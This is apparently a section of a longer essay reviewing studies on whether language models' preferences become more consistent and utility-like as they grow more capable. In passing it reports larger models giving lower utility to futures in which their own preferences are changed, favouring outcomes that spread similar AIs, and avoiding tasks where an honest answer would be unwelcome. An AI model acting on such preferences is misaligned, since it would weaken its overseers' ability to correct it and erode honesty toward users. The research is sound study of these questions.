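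Commitment therefore survives competition, as does anger where it is the best available way to commit. Anger may be the only way for animals, which can't sign contracts or publish their preferences. People have other ways but still rely on anger in disputes too small, too sudden or too unusual for a contract to cover. An AI would need something like anger only if it couldn't specify its commitments in advance or prove them to others more directly.

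Anger and a written commitment can also differ only slightly. One AI might give revenge no weight until someone harms it, and then give it a great deal. That is anger in the functional sense, because an internal state has changed the agent's evaluations. Another might have a fixed utility function that always ranks "punish whoever harmed me" above "let it go". Both would retaliate in the same cases, so selection by results alone could not favour either.

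Selection could favour calculating agents if rivals inspected agents before dealing with them. Miller and colleagues suggest that many AIs might converge on utility functions that others can easily verify, and a fixed clause in a utility function is probably easier to verify than an emotional state that comes and goes. Competition would then push AI systems towards explicit objectives because rivals could read them, even if calculating with them didn't improve decisions.

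## Do language models' preferences grow more consistent with capability?

Researchers can offer a language model many choices and check whether its answers are consistent, though nobody can yet read an objective from the model's network. A preference here means a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not any feeling is involved. If pressure against exploitable preferences is already shaping AI systems, more capable models should choose more consistently than weaker ones.

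### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time and made it choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

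They then fitted utilities to these records. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ, with variance σ². The chance that a model chooses x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If an apartment has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the apartment 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares come as close as possible to the recorded ones.

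Fitting utilities to a model's choices tests whether its preferences are consistent, because inconsistent preferences fit poorly. Suppose a model chose a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot and a parrot over a kayak, each 80% of the time. No three mean utilities can reproduce that pattern, and the best fit makes them equal and predicts 50% for every pair. If fitted utilities also predict choices left out of the fitting, the model's answers must follow something close to a single ranking.

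Mazeika and colleagues found that these predictions became more accurate as models grew. Preference cycles also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility, even when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with the possible winners of an election. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

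Averaging over both orders would make a model that always answered "A" seem indifferent between all 500 outcomes, because each would win exactly half its comparisons. The fitted utilities therefore leave out the effect of position, though a single answer may depend heavily on it. Larger models also had more decisive preferences, but this could be partly because they relied less on position.

A good fit also does not show how a model chooses, since the agent with a fixed list of fruits would fit perfectly too. Mazeika and colleagues found that simple probes could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it read the description, and that the probes worked better in larger models. But as with the Sokoban network, a probe's success alone does not show that the model uses these values when it chooses.

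Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Omohundro would expect this, although they stress that it doesn't mean present models resist such changes. Mazeika and colleagues also scored outcomes by how far each would spread AIs similar to the model. These scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities, above 0.5 in some cases. This is far short of valuing descendants above everything else, which Hanson predicted.

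One trend goes against growing consistency. When choosing between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, more capable models discounted the future more like people do, along a hyperbolic curve. A simple version values a payment at

amount / (1 + k × months of delay).

With k at 0.1, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 now, so the agent takes $1,000 today. If the same choice is a year away, the $1,000 is worth $455 now and the $1,150 is worth $479, so the agent prefers to wait. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again. A trader could charge it a fee for switching to the later payment and another for switching back. An agent that discounted by the same percentage every month would never reverse its preference, but that pattern fitted the models less well as they became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about choices in which the earlier payment was immediate, so the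 reversal is a prediction from the hyperbolic curve.

### Do preferences survive small improvements?

Philosophers often object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally prefer an improved version of A to B.

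Ajayi and colleagues took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had one AI model write three worse and three better versions of each. After people and a second AI model had checked these, 100 "ladders" of seven versions remained. The researchers then had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements about other things, 20 times per pair. A model passes on a given ladder and statement if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. For example, a model that chose the fifth version slightly less often than the fourth would fail, even if the other versions were in the right order.

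Across 16 combinations of model and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but their choices did not reliably reflect this ranking when they compared those versions with something else.

The table gives pass rates for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without written reasoning.

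| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning helped at every size, and the middle-sized model did best. Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, though GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning.

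The pass rate is an imperfect measure of consistency because a model also passes if its choices never change. Unchanging choices can be reasonable, since someone might prefer saving a species to any version of a pay rise, but a high score can also reflect indifference to the improvements. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, yet only 58.0% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable trend across the seven versions, the lowest share of any configuration. Reasoning also reduced this share at all three GPT-5.4 sizes, for instance from 86.1% to 76.8% in Nano. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from models responding less to the improvements.

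### Sensible about money, sensitive to the menu

In early studies of animal choice, adding a poor third option sometimes changed which of the first two an animal preferred. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran a similar test on 12 language models. Each model chose between investments described only by their expected return and risk, and had to answer with a single letter.

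A language model scores every possible next word or letter and picks higher-scoring ones more often. Buchanan and Foster read these scores directly for seven models with openly available weights. This let them measure how strongly a model leans towards an option, which a single choice doesn't reveal. For the other five models, they relied mostly on repeated choices.

The models were almost perfectly consistent on the economic content. Every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. When a model's choices implied that it should prefer one investment to another, it nearly always did. The lowest score on this measure was 85.7%, and four of the twelve models, including both of OpenAI's, scored 100%.

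All 12 models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude in one number, β, using the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent and σ measures the risk. Suppose one investment returns 14% with a σ of 35 and another returns 8% with a σ of 15. A model prefers the safer one if its β is above about 0.0053. Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.0031, would take the riskier investment, and Ministral 3 (8B), with 0.0114, the safer one. Someone who delegates such a decision without further instructions gets the risk attitude of whichever model they happen to use.

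The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. When offered two identical investments, most of them strongly favoured one position on the menu. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others also shifted the odds between the original two. Scores for resisting this shift, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). For a single choice, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15. A model that had chosen each of the original two half the time would then choose one of them 94% of the time. If it had already chosen one 99.9% of the time, the same change in the other direction would lower that to about 98.5%. The shift can therefore reverse close decisions, but it usually doesn't change which investment the model ranks higher.

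These scores are a poor guide to whether capability brings consistency. Larger models in both the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 families had lower scores than smaller ones, but the scores they gave each option also responded more strongly to differences in value. When a model's option scores are more responsive overall, the same relative disturbance changes the odds more. Llama 3.1 (8B) had the weakest response to value of any model tested, which probably helps explain why the third investment affected it so little.

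### Do models act on their preferences?

A model gives up nothing by saying which of two outcomes it prefers. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The pool had 180 real questions from Quora and 20 artificial ones, designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they can write anything they like. In another experiment, the models chose between workplace tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations.

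More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (capability and cycle frequency had a correlation of −0.67), and their preferences were stronger. This agrees with Mazeika's result, though the study used different material and newer models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The order of the options again explains part of the trend. Some models chose whichever option came first, or second, at least 76% of the time when the options were otherwise equal. Without those models, the correlation for questions was −0.60 across the remaining 14, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For workplace tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep the biased models in, because a cycle is inconsistent whatever causes it. That is right if the question is whether a trader could exploit the model,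 since the trader could control the order. But if models mainly lose their position bias as they improve, the trend is weak evidence that they are acquiring a utility function.

The preferences were often not ones a developer would choose. Nearly every model preferred the artificial questions to all kinds of real ones. Models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Given a choice between a shorter and a longer version of a task, they favoured the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference grew with capability, although many people want AI precisely for tedious work.

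Besides choosing tasks, models could act on their preferences by working harder for results they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models using Mazeika's method, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three AI judges compared the texts without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

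| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The first figure is no better than chance. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake. The models could have done better, since a direct appeal improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. They also took into account what the sponsor would fund, since harmful outcomes made their work worse. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference.

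One explanation is that the fitted utilities describe how models answer questions about outcomes and have little influence on anything else. Another is that developers have trained models to work equally well for any acceptable purpose. An assistant that wrote better essays for its favourite causes would be less useful, so training may have weakened the link between preference and effort without changing the preferences. The models' worse work for harmful outcomes also fits this second explanation, because developers train models not to assist with harm. Under either explanation, a model's utilities would be a poor basis for predicting its effort. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time, which might behave differently.

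### Do longer chains of reasoning make failures more random?

An agent that steadily pursued the wrong goal would tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often AI failures look like this. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Variance here comes from running one trained model repeatedly, not from using different samples of data as in the case for heuristics. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

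The table shows this calculation for a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is A. It uses squared error, one of three measures that gave Hägele and colleagues similar results.

| How the model answers | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

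Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about safety. They measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that came from variance, and found that it rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, but they only partly explain this pattern. Among runs on the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

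Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that minimises a simple mathematical function step by step. Even in these networks, variance came to account for most of the remaining error as size increased. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

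The objection to this forecast is that error-incoherence does not measure whether an agent has a goal. The last two rows of the table show part of the problem. The model that is right 90% of the time is better in practice, but it is more incoherent because its bias has fallen faster than its variance. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that a model can make fewer errors and still score as more incoherent.

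Bias is also measured against the answer the experimenter wants, not against any goal the model might have. An agent with a steady goal can still vary its behaviour, as when a burglar breaks into a different house every night, or a student who wants full marks guesses differently each time on a question that is too hard. The reflex forager pursues nothing, yet all its error is bias, because it makes the same mistake every day when the berries fail. Applying the measure to goals would require checking whether a model's varied actions lead to the same final result, such as keeping itself running, and few benchmark questions allow that.

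The finding about reasoning does not necessarily contradict Ajayi's result that reasoning usually makes preferences more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared runs where the model happened to reason for longer or shorter periods. A long run may be a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. Incoherence fell slightly when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger budget for reasoning, and it also fell when they combined several answers.

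### Why do the results differ?

The results disagree partly because the tests differ in strictness. Suppose a model has a perfect ranking of outcomes but picks the wrong one in 1% of comparisons, at random. About 1% of its triples will then contain a cycle. If each step up a seven-version ladder also has a 1% chance of going the wrong way, the model will fail on about 6% of ladders, because each ladder has six steps. With a 5% error rate, just under 5% of triples would contain cycles, but the model would fail on 26% of ladders. The same model can therefore look highly consistent on Mazeika's test and much less so on Ajayi's. This does not explain the whole difference. The largest models in Mazeika's 2025 study had cycles in fewer than 1% of triples, which would predict a ladder pass rate of at least about 94%, but the best pass rate in Ajayi's later study was 80.1%.

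The tests also measure different kinds of consistency. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently yet fail to notice small improvements, or rank investments consistently even though the strength of each preference depends on which other options are offered. Mazeika found that GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the questions were in other languages or followed a long programming task. We can infer little from that consistency about whether the model would write a better essay for a cause it ranks highly.

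In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes replacing such selected tests with complete ones. Economists have proved that certain finite sets of choices are consistent with maximising some utility function if and only if they meet a stated condition. If a model's choices meet that condition, no further test of the same choices could show otherwise.

For example, suppose a model has $10 to spend. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it buys two apples and four pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys four apples and two pears. Each day, the model could have bought the other day's basket for only $8 but rejected it. No utility function that always rises with more fruit fits both choices. A common score for such data is the largest share of the budget at which the contradiction disappears. Here it is 80%, so the model behaves as if it might be wasting a fifth of its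 money.

Such a test may be easy to pass when there are few choices. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 99.7% on this score, higher than people in similar experiments, but the experiment used only two goods and a limited number of budgets. He also reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested language models against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. Andrews considers it still contested whether consistent values emerge with scale. He adds that even a perfect score would show only that some objective fits the choices, and that objective could be terrible.

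### Selection for maximisation, imitation or training?

Where consistency rises with capability, the rise has at least three possible causes. Models may be under pressure to maximise something, they may be imitating consistent text, or developers may be training consistency into them.

Imitation is the best-supported explanation of what models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models grew, and suggest that this is because they learn from much the same text. The models' discounting also became more like that of humans, which fits this explanation and is hard to explain as progress towards ideal maximisation. Ajayi and colleagues also tested a version of GLM-4.5 that had learned only to predict text. How good an option was helped to predict the model's choices on 99% of ladders, so its preferences had some order before anyone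 trained it as an assistant. It passed the strict test only 10.1% of the time, but the researchers calculated its preferences from exact probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

Better comprehension may account for much of the improvement in consistency. A model that misreads one option in twenty will seem to have circular preferences even if the text it learned from implied a clear ranking. As it gets better at reading the options and less influenced by their order, those cycles will disappear without any change in what it values.

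Direct training can alter preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards each of two chosen levels of risk aversion, one near zero, and its later choices matched the targets closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to choose as a simulated assembly of American citizens would, and its new preferences carried over to situations outside the training. Andrews suggests that developers could also penalise inconsistency during training, without specifying what the model should prefer. If they do, future models may pass every consistency test because they were trained on those tests, and passing would no longer be evidence that capability produces maximisers.

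Selection for maximisation has the least direct support. None of these experiments followed models through a process in which consistent models replaced inconsistent ones that had lost money or customers. The models' growing dislike of tedious work also fits poorly with a simple selection explanation, because it seems to make them less useful. Wang and colleagues had no versions of their models from before assistant training, so they could not tell when in training such preferences arose.

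An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could train copies of one model to trade, half of them against rivals that exploit circular preferences and half for just as long without such rivals. Both groups would have learned from the same text and would understand the options about equally well. If only the exploited group became more consistent, and remained so when choosing among things it had never traded, that would be evidence of the pressure Omohundro described. If it became more consistent only about the goods it had traded, the training would have removed particular flaws, much as evolution might have produced birds that ignore shiny bumpers.

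Even if preferences generally grew more consistent with capability, that would not show how the network produces them. Adding emotion vectors to Claude changed which activities it chose, so states resembling affect can help produce the preferences that a fitted utility function summarises. A model whose choices came entirely from such states could still have perfectly consistent preferences if the states responded to the same options in the same way each time.
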